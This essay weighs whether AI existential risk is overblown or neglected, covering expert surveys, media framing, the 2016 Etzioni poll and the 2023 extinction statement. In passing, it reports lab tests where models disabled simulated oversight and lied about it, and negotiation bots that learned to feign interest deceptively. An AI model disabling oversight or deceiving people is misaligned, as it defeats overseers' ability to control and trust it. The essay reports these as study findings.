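# Is AI Risk Overblown or Neglected? Expert Opinion, Media Coverage and the Case for Safety Research

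## What is disputed: how likely, how soon and how much attention

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and severely reduce humanity's control over its future. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, all founding figures of computing, raised this concern decades before anyone could build such a system. The concern became widely known only in the 2010s, and people have argued since then about whether the danger is overblown or neglected.

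As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. No system yet outperforms people at nearly everything. Methods for making models behave as intended, and for noticing when they don't, are still imperfect.

### Three questions

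The dispute over whether AI risk is overblown or neglected involves three separate questions: how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it could happen, and whether the attention it gets from researchers and the press is in proportion to its size.

Suppose that AI has a 2% chance of wiping out humanity, and that the danger, if it comes, is about thirty years away. A newspaper that prints "AI could end humanity by 2030" has then exaggerated the risk, because the date is decades too early and most readers will imagine odds much worse than one in fifty. Yet a 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and if only a few hundred people in the world were working to prevent them, the problem would be badly under-researched. The risk can therefore be overblown in the media and still be neglected by researchers. Even with thirty years left, there could be good reason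 to start the research now, because it might take most of that time.

A risk with high odds is not necessarily neglected either. A 20% risk could already receive too much money if nobody knew how to spend additional money usefully. Neglectedness therefore means how little effort a problem receives relative to both its size and what more effort could achieve.

People in the actual debate also answer these questions separately. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) called human-level general intelligence remote and told policymakers to put more urgent harms first, but still supported continued research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. In autumn 2026, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) granted in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that AI is dangerous, but warned that "doomerism may be counterproductive". Alexander, a psychiatrist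 and blogger, has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. The two disagree sharply about probability but much less about what to do. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, pointed out that both think AI is dangerous, both want regulation and neither wants a ban.

### The argument, and where sceptics leave it

The basic case for existential risk needs only a few steps:

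1. AI systems become more capable than people.
2. Their aims turn out not to be the ones people intended.
3. They gain the means to resist correction, and use them.

Superintelligence is the usual name for an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in a 2014 book, and his definition covers planning and persuasion as well as calculation. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that the system must keep doing so as it grows more capable. Misalignment can be mundane. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place, and when the researchers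 moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

A system with a wrong aim can be expected to resist correction, because almost any aim is easier to reach if the system stays switched on, keeps its aim unchanged and commands more resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. It requires no malice and, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) stresses, no consciousness. The starkest version of the argument is *The Problem*, in which Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concluded that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably lead to human extinction.

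Some sceptics doubt that AI will become capable enough to be dangerous. Brookings cited a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Brookings also found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. That second claim has not held up well, since AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Progress could still stall short of superintelligence, but that may not remove the danger. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe in *AI Survival Stories* that millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and its weapons could also be a threat.

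Others accept that AI systems could become capable enough to be dangerous but doubt that they would have dangerous aims. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) agrees that power is useful for many goals. Money is too, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that predicting catastrophe requires showing that AI systems would want power so badly, and care so little about the harm, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Showing slight misalignment is not enough, since even a system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned. Thorstad also asked a language model whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

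The bank robbery example is the stronger part of this argument. A model's good answer shows that it can recognise the right thing to do, but not that it will do it when acting on its own. In laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Researchers designed the tests to provoke such behaviour, so the results don't establish the premise Thorstad finds missing either. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that critics such as Thorstad find a lack of support for the power-seeking claim, which is a weaker objection than finding it false.

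Another group expects people to be able to correct course in time. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, and so would have reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, and humanity would have many chances to stop before reaching that point. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that these chances would be of little use once a superintelligence exists, since it could earn money on financial markets and persuade people to help it. This reply relies heavily on defining a superintelligence as better than people at everything, which includes getting past safeguards. Human checks would be more effective against a system that is better than people only at most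 things.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) disputes the last step of the argument. He expects superintelligence eventually, but says he has never seen a sophisticated account of how a hostile one would manage to kill every last person. This is a good objection to predictions of extinction but a weaker one to predictions that humanity will lose control for good, so the definition of existential risk matters. Swoboda and colleagues reserve the term mainly for extinction, while Cappelen and colleagues also count a drastic, lasting fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Two experts who give different probabilities may have different outcomes in mind.

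### Putting a number on it

Cappelen and colleagues turn the argument around and ask how humanity might survive. They find four ways: science hits a barrier, the world bans further development, powerful systems turn out to have harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable the harmful ones. Any one of these is enough, so disaster requires all four to fail. The probability of disaster is therefore a product, in which each factor is the chance that one protection fails given that the earlier ones already have:

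P(disaster) = P(no barrier) × P(no ban) × P(harmful goals) × P(oversight fails)

If each of the four protections has a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all of them fail is one in sixteen, or about 6%. A sceptic who gives each a two-in-three chance of holding still gets slightly more than 1%. Lowering the figure to one in ten thousand requires 90% confidence in every protection, and Cappelen and colleagues think the level of confidence needed to dismiss the risk is unreasonable.

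The method tends to overestimate the risk, though. Dung objects in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that the four stories may not cover every way of surviving. A world with many superhuman systems, none of them dominant, fits poorly into any of the four. Each way of surviving that is left out raises the estimated risk. An older argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tends to underestimate it. He lists six claims that must all be true for power-seeking AI to cause a catastrophe, and even if each has an 80% probability, they multiply to only 26%. His argument also leaves out other kinds of AI disaster, such as a terrorist group using an AI-designed virus.

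None of these factors comes from counting past cases, because there are no past cases to count. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins. That is a fair warning against precision, but it doesn't support a low number any more than a high one. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence on power-seeking AI in 2023, concluded that extreme confidence was hard to justify in either direction, and the arithmetic above is no reason to disagree.

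### Dates and headlines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Most serious timelines spread their probability over many years, but news reports tend to give only one year, which can leave out much of the forecast. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will more likely than not come after 2030. The most likely year (the mode) is then 2027, but the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, is after 2030.

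A near date makes a story urgent, because readers see that the danger concerns them and their children, and editors have a reason to run the piece today. But the forecast can be discredited when the date arrives. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that deadline passed in 2023. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, written in late November, mocked *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write, by noting that its year was about six weeks off. He did mention that 2027 was only the forecasters' most likely year and that their medians were later. In the scenario, extinction comes in mid-2030. Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, went further and treated the AI industry's record of failed predictions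 as a reason to trust its insiders less than other commentators.

How much a missed date should count against a forecaster depends on how confident the forecast was. If superintelligence does not arrive in 2027, that would be a bad miss for a forecaster who gave that year a 90% chance but only a small one for a forecaster who gave it 15%. In either case, the miss is little evidence of whether a superintelligence would be safe, whenever it arrives.

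Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject a report stresses, and it can change how readers judge that subject. Dates are one way to frame a story. An editor could write "Scientists warn AI may wipe out humanity" or "AI catastrophe unlikely for decades" from the 2% example, and both would be accurate. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, wrote that anyone reading the headlines of early September could be forgiven for thinking AI was about to exterminate humanity. Marcus complained in the same month that the media too rarely separate what insiders are in a position to know from what they are guessing.

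### Who holds which view

Researchers worried about loss of control take every step of the argument seriously, but their estimates of the risk differ. Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if AI development continues as it is. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called 10% within twenty years a reasonable figure to give governments, and on another occasion put the risk above 50%. Bengio and colleagues, writing for policymakers with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, described the likelihood as uncertain and the severity as potentially extreme.

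Some researchers, including the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, focus on immediate harms such as bias, disinformation, fraud and job loss. Many of them doubt the argument for existential risk, but their main complaint is that attention to this risk reduces attention to immediate harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. The journalist Natasha Lennard (2026) makes this complaint in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* on behalf of people who live with data centres and AI-guided weapons now.

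Those who expect slow and manageable change think society will have time to adapt, and some of them describe AI as a "normal technology". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) places them under a "replacement" doctrine, in which AI takes over much human work without ending or remaking civilisation. The paper also includes a group that the debate over whether AI risk is overblown or neglected tends to miss. These people expect superintelligence soon and expect its builders to keep control of it, but they fear what the first country or company to own it will do to everyone else.

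Optimists and pessimists about AI differ mostly in what they predict. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyze what guests on one long-running podcast had said about AI, and a 2026 revision compared thousands of pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk. About two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned forecasts or causes, and about a ninth concerned values. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer on the optimistic side, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes superintelligence cannot be controlled, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually and whether a serious failure would allow a second try. The shares are rough because podcast guests are not a random sample and language models did the sorting.

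AI companies are hard to place in this dispute because they build the systems and also issue some of the loudest warnings. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists the motives that cynics suspect: advertising the product's power, drawing attention away from present harms, and winning rules that shut out smaller rivals. He answers that independent researchers are just as worried, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. His answer addresses whether the warnings are sincere, but sincere people can still be wrong about the odds, and their warnings can still benefit their companies.

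Journalists relay all these people's views to the public, and they choose whom to quote, which of a forecaster's dates to print, and whether to keep "could" in the headline. Some journalists, including Lennard and Franzen, also take part in the dispute themselves.

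## The first headlines and the 2016 dispute over expert opinion

### How the subject became news

Existential risk from AI became a regular subject of mainstream news in 2014. One of the first occasions was the release of the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher. That May, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used it as the starting point for *Stephen Hawking*, an article in The Independent. They wrote that if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, people would not simply leave the lights on for them, yet "this is more or less what is happening with AI". They thought the risk, though decades away, was being neglected, with little serious research outside a few non-profit institutes.

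Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year and became a bestseller. Bostrom compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb, but also wrote that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had more influence on the headlines. In August 2014 he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* reported two months later. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) shows that he made his most famous remark in answer to an audience member at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology symposium on 24 October. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, published the remark at greater length. "If I had to guess" at the biggest existential threat, Musk said of AI, "it's probably that". He suggested some regulatory oversight, then compared AI developers to the man in stories who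 summons a demon and is sure he can control it. Within three days of the symposium, Kedmey (2014) wrote in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* that Musk had warned "in no uncertain terms", although Musk had presented his answer as a guess.

Hawking's best-known warning also began with a question about something else, when a BBC interviewer asked him in December about the new software he used to speak. He replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, a chatbot developer, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time". Hawking mentioned no robots in the remarks the BBC printed, but AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) added a comparison with the "Terminator" films, and City AM's *Stephen Hawking* turned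 his warning into one about a "robot revolution".

Press pictures also drew on science fiction. eTeknix's *Elon Musk* illustrated the demon remark with a picture from *Terminator 2*, and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, later complained that press pictures used to be "always Terminator, 100 percent", according to The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*. Musk had drawn on science fiction himself, saying that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" beside what was possible, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reported.

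The films misled readers about the argument itself, which doesn't depend on robots or malice, and about when its proponents expected human-level AI. Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) to correct both errors. He wrote that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted research to start anyway because they thought the research would take several decades.

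In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. CNET and the BBC presented this mild document as a call to protect humanity from machines. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused journalists who wrote such stories of lying, and quoted Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had worked on the letter, as saying that a machine takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". After Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for safety research, the magazine had to add that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

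### Overpopulation on Mars

In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, answered Musk and Hawking that he saw no realistic path from the technology of the time to the danger they described. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he put in writing what became the sceptics' most durable line, that worrying about evil superintelligence today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars when "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". Higginbotham (2016), *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that he repeated the comparison at a conference a year later and named job losses as the real concern.

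The wording of the remark changed as people repeated it. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quoted a version that ends "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out", and contrasted it with an open letter asking the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons, a much nearer problem than superintelligence.

That ending contains a second claim, which does not follow from the first. Ng had good reason to say in 2015 that nobody knew how to get from image recognition to superintelligence. But whether there would be enough time later depends on how quickly the danger develops once it is visible and how long the remedy takes. On Mars there would be enough time, since a settlement would fill up over generations and the settlers could track its population. The comparison therefore assumes that the danger will leave time to respond, which is what it is supposed to prove. A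 commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion (the initials stand for "unfriendly AI"), made the related objection that Ng had picked a problem that it would be absurd to work on now.

### Etzioni's poll

Both sides claimed that experts agreed with them. Popular Science described researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence as "in the extreme minority", while *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, listed prominent researchers who had warned about the risk. Lists of names cannot show how common a view is. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, decided to count how many experts held each view.

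In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, it quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to far outdo the cleverest people at almost everything, including social skills, and then asked a single question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41%.

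| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He concluded that the experts saw no threat because the last two rows add up to 92.5%, and he called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He also printed some of the Fellows' comments, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reproduced several of them. One Fellow predicted "centuries most likely". Another called Bostrom a professional scaremonger and likened him to Donald Trump.

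Etzioni was responding to an earlier survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, and he had reason to want a better sample. Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 72 of the earlier survey's 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, a group that could be expected to predict early dates. Only 29 came from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors. The Fellows were more eminent and included Geoffrey Hinton, who has since become one of the best-known people warning about AI.

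### The reply

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell answered Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They first pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. Müller and Bostrom had asked about the danger, and more than half of their most-cited respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. That is some evidence of worry, though with 29 respondents "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. Muehlhauser had reported that the same group gave existential catastrophe an average probability of only 8%.

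Russell then pointed out that he was one of the Fellows who had replied to the poll, and that he had chosen "more than 25 years". Etzioni's method therefore counted one of the most prominent people worried about AI as someone who saw no threat. It would have counted Bostrom the same way, since he thought the dates in his own survey were too early.

Dafoe and Russell also observed that Etzioni could as easily have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". The figure is correct, although "inevitable" is too strong for people who only expected superintelligent AI eventually. The same eighty answers could produce a reassuring headline or an alarming one because neither headline was about the question Etzioni had asked.

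Etzioni replied that November. He apologised for printing the Trump comparison and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said they still differed on many details, but he did not defend the inference that superintelligence is no threat because it is far off.

### When should research start?

Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore climate change, because its worst effects are more than 25 years away. The comparison shows that distant dangers can matter. It does less to show that AI is one of them, because climate scientists can measure the atmosphere, while nobody in 2016 had a superintelligence to study.

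What matters is the date of the danger minus the time the remedy takes. Walsh's survey of early 2017 gives some numbers to work with. He asked when a computer would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. These are the median answers, with Müller and Bostrom's for comparison:

| Who answered | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
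|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom: 170 people working in AI | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Walsh: 200 AI researchers | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh: 101 robotics researchers | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Walsh: readers of a news website | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Suppose that making such systems safe takes 25 years of research. Someone who accepts even odds of being too late can use the AI researchers' date of 2061 and begin in 2036. Someone who accepts only a one-in-ten chance of being late must be ready by 2035 and should have begun in 2010. In 2016, these two people could accept the same forecast and still disagree about whether the work can wait twenty years or is already six years overdue. They disagree about how much risk to run and, if either doubts the 25-year estimate, about how hard the problem is.

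It also does not follow that a serious danger needing decades of research is worth working on today, because early work can be wasted. Dafoe and Russell recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day later. This episode is a good warning against expert confidence, but a physicist who had set out in 1933 to make reactors safe would have had little to go on, since nobody discovered fission until 1938.

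LeCun argued for waiting in an interview that Gizmodo discussed. He said that people learned to build aeroplanes that don't crash by building aeroplanes, and that AI will be similar. Selman thought that "a few people" should try to define the superintelligence problem, but that there was nothing yet to guard against. Even Muehlhauser granted that the technical problems might look less daunting after a few more decades of AI research, or that the world might cooperate once the danger was close, as it did when it banned ozone-damaging chemicals.

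Waiting makes sense only if systems worth studying appear well before dangerous ones do, and if somebody is ready to study them. Developments since 2016 partly support both sides. The laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight could not have been run in 2016, because they needed models that did not exist yet. But the question behind those tests, whether a system with a goal will resist correction, came from people who had worked on it without any such system. Dafoe and Russell traced the underlying problem to a 1960 statement by Norbert Wiener. A small early effort on concepts, ready to grow once there was something to experiment on, seems like the right approach for 2016, and it is close to what Selman proposed.

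### The chatbots that Facebook did not shut down

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook came across a harmless example of LeCun's point in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), for which they built chatbots that bargained over a few books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own values for the items and could not see the other's, and neither scored points unless they agreed on how to divide the items. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised by bargaining for points.

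In some early runs, the researchers rewarded the bots for the deals they got but forgot to reward them for using English. Over thousands of conversations, the bots drifted into lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that the repetition may have carried meaning, since saying "the" five times could be a way to ask for five copies of something. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it changed the training. In the published experiments, only one of the two bots learned from the bargaining, and it regularly went back to practising on human dialogues.

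The story took about six weeks to become frightening. In June, a writer at The Atlantic found the language drift in "a buried line" of Facebook's report and called it a glimpse of the future of language, which Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) noted with interest. The fact-checking site Snopes found nothing menacing in a mid-July Fast Co. Design article. The next day, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was an existential threat, and the coverage became more alarming. By the end of July, The Sun was asking "Are machines taking over?" and Australia's Seven News was calling the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). BBC's *The 'creepy Facebook AI' story that captivated the media* recorded that the Mirror's headline cited an expert's warning that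 "robot intelligence is dangerous" and that The Sun added pictures of androids.

"There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," Mike Lewis, the lead researcher, told Snopes. He did say that the team had stopped the runs in which the bots abandoned English, so the story had some basis in fact. Connected to India's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible, says Indian-origin researcher* reported Batra's response that, by the newspapers' standard, every AI researcher shuts down an AI whenever they stop a job on a machine. Despite the corrections, Sorokopud (2021), in *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic*, found the story still circulating four years later, with pictures of scary robots.

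Those headlines were about the bots' gibberish, not the result in the published paper that bears most on AI risk. Lewis and colleagues reported that their bots had "learnt to deceive". A bot would feign interest in an item worth nothing to it, then later give it up as a concession. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and the people whose negotiations the bots had imitated were generally honest. Bluffing over hats is harmless, but this was a real instance of a system finding a dishonest way to reach a goal.

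### The 2016 dates, ten years on

The first of Etzioni's four answers covered the years up to March 2026. No Fellow chose it, and no AI system yet fits Bostrom's definition, so all 80 were right on that point. Only six Fellows chose the second answer, which covers 2026 to 2041, so the other 74 will have been wrong if superintelligence arrives in that period.

That is easier to imagine than it was in 2016. Selman had told Popular Science that it was "much less clear" whether computers would ever be great programmers or great mathematicians, and that the barriers might be fundamental. AI now excels at both. In 2017 Walsh listed natural language understanding, common sense and handling physical objects among the fundamental difficulties, and concluded that society might have more time to prepare than the public feared. The news readers he surveyed, who gave much earlier dates than the experts,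 look less naive today.

Faster progress weakens Etzioni's argument. Anyone who was calm in 2016 only because superintelligence was more than 25 years away has less reason to be calm now, and less time for research if it turns out to be needed. But faster progress is not evidence that a superintelligence would have harmful aims. Dafoe and Russell's point that a distant date does not show AI is safe also implies that a near date does not show it is dangerous. Finding out what researchers think about the danger required questions about it, which later, larger surveys included.

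The argument that the current state of AI leaves "plenty of time" continued after the poll. In July 2025 Brookings repeated Ng's comparison and argued that there was "still plenty of time" to solve alignment because, it claimed, AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. That claim went out of date within about a year. There may still be enough time, but the argument for it now needs a different premise.

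## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge that it distracts

Etzioni and his critics argued about superintelligence in a technology magazine. Within seven years the argument had reached governments and the general public, largely because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and anyone could try a capable language model. In the spring of 2023, AI researchers and executives signed two open letters about the danger, and the second listed extinction from AI alongside nuclear war.

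### The pause letter and the 22-word statement

The first letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, its strongest model at the time. The institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. It said developers and outside experts should use the time to write shared safety rules that would make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It also called for new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

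Fortune (2023) reported that the Future of Life Institute's open letter drew more than 1,100 signatories in its first days, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's own count later passed 31,000. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), the institute said its staff had written the text after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. It also admitted that somebody had maliciously added false names before the launch.

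Not all of the genuine signatories wanted the pause they had signed for. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec questioned 37 of them for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and existential risk was not their main concern. They all objected to how fast companies were releasing systems that nobody fully understood, and they worried about misinformation, job losses and the power of a few firms. Their answers cannot establish how common each view was among the tens of thousands who signed, but they show that a signature did not always mean support for a pause or fear of extinction.

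No laboratory paused, and on 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement. The center wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that a long list of remedies would have diluted the message. The short text also let people sign even if they disagreed about how a catastrophe might happen and what to do about it.

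The statement had more impressive signatories than any earlier warning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Bart Selman also signed, eight years after telling Popular Science that he and his colleagues were not very worried about a machine takeover.

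The signatories gave no probability and no date. Someone who put the risk at 1% over fifty years could sign alongside someone who expected extinction within ten years. They endorsed a claim about priorities, but the center headed its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the size of the risk. Similarly, the New York Times ran Roose's (2023) article under a present-tense headline, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, although the article began by reporting that AI "might one day" threaten humanity's existence.

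*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response published on the website fast.ai, focused on the statement's lack of a date. It argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that the world in 2023 already faced a pandemic and, because of the war in Ukraine, an imminent threat of nuclear conflict. It also argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut down their data centres. This is a fair challenge to anyone who believes the danger is immediate, but it has less force against a signatory who thinks the danger is twenty years away and the remedy will take twenty years to find.

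### Too much alarm or too little

Commentators agreed that the press had handled the statement badly but disagreed about what it had done wrong. In an analysis published that week, CNN complained that news organisations had treated the warning as "just another headline". Some major outlets had not featured it on their home pages. The writer compared the coverage to that of the early days of the coronavirus pandemic, when newsrooms reported a growing threat without conveying how serious it was.

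Other journalists made the opposite complaint. In Fast Company Middle East's *POV*, a technology reporter called the coverage "credulous", saying that no outlet had fully established how the statement came about and that television had let signatories deliver "schlocky science fiction, unchallenged". Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* noted that TIME had put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover in June and described the media of that period as "flooded with doomsday scenarios". Techdirt's *2023* called that year "The Year Of AI Panic". Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* called AI coverage only "sometimes" alarmist.

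These complaints can both be true. CNN was writing about the prominence and urgency of coverage, while Fast Company was writing about whether reporters had checked the claims. An editor could run a warning in a minor slot without examining it, and both criticisms would apply. Both sides also argued from examples, and memorable covers are a poor guide to what newspapers usually print. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covered news from 27 countries, found that existential risks were a small part of the reporting on AI's dangers.

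Article counts cannot show how much coverage the danger deserves, because that depends on how large the danger is. In 2022 John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that existential threats should come first in the news because other issues could not play out without a civilisation. Critics of the 2023 statement think this order of priorities does harm.

### What would distraction mean?

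The distraction hypothesis is that talking about extinction causes people to do less about immediate harms than they otherwise would. The linguist Emily Bender expressed it in a tweet, saying that when "AI bros" shout that there is a monster, people should pull off the mask, as Scooby-Doo does in the children's cartoon.

Bender had already made the case at more length, with three co-authors of an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that the Future of Life Institute had annoyed them by citing that paper in the pause letter. Their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), called it dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wanted regulation to address exploited workers and stolen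 data, synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

They also wrote that the letter addressed none of these ongoing harms. That is too strong, since the institute had asked for watermarking, which the critics had also proposed, and had objected to leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders". But the letter did not mention the workers who filter disturbing output or the artists whose work companies had taken. The institute answered in its FAQs that it was also deeply concerned about present harms, and that present and future dangers were "not mutually exclusive".

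That June, the editors of Nature argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They said it also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker was most concerned about "what's not being said", according to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*. She pointed out that most people in the technology industry need not worry about being denied a loan or parole because of a biased algorithm.

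Richards and colleagues argued that attention to one danger reduces action on others for three reasons. People have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so one dramatic worry can crowd out several duller ones. Governments can pass only a limited number of laws a year. Funders have to choose, which is why the world spends little on deflecting asteroids even though an impact could be catastrophic. They concluded that making extinction a *global priority* necessarily takes resources from problems such as surveillance and biased decisions. They thought research on existential risk should continue, but rank below pandemics and nuclear war.

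The word "necessarily" is too strong. Attention is finite, but attention to extinction could come at the expense of celebrity news or technology news unrelated to harm. It could also lead to action on other harms, as when a legislator who first takes an interest in AI because of extinction later writes a law on deepfakes. Which of these happens most is an empirical question.

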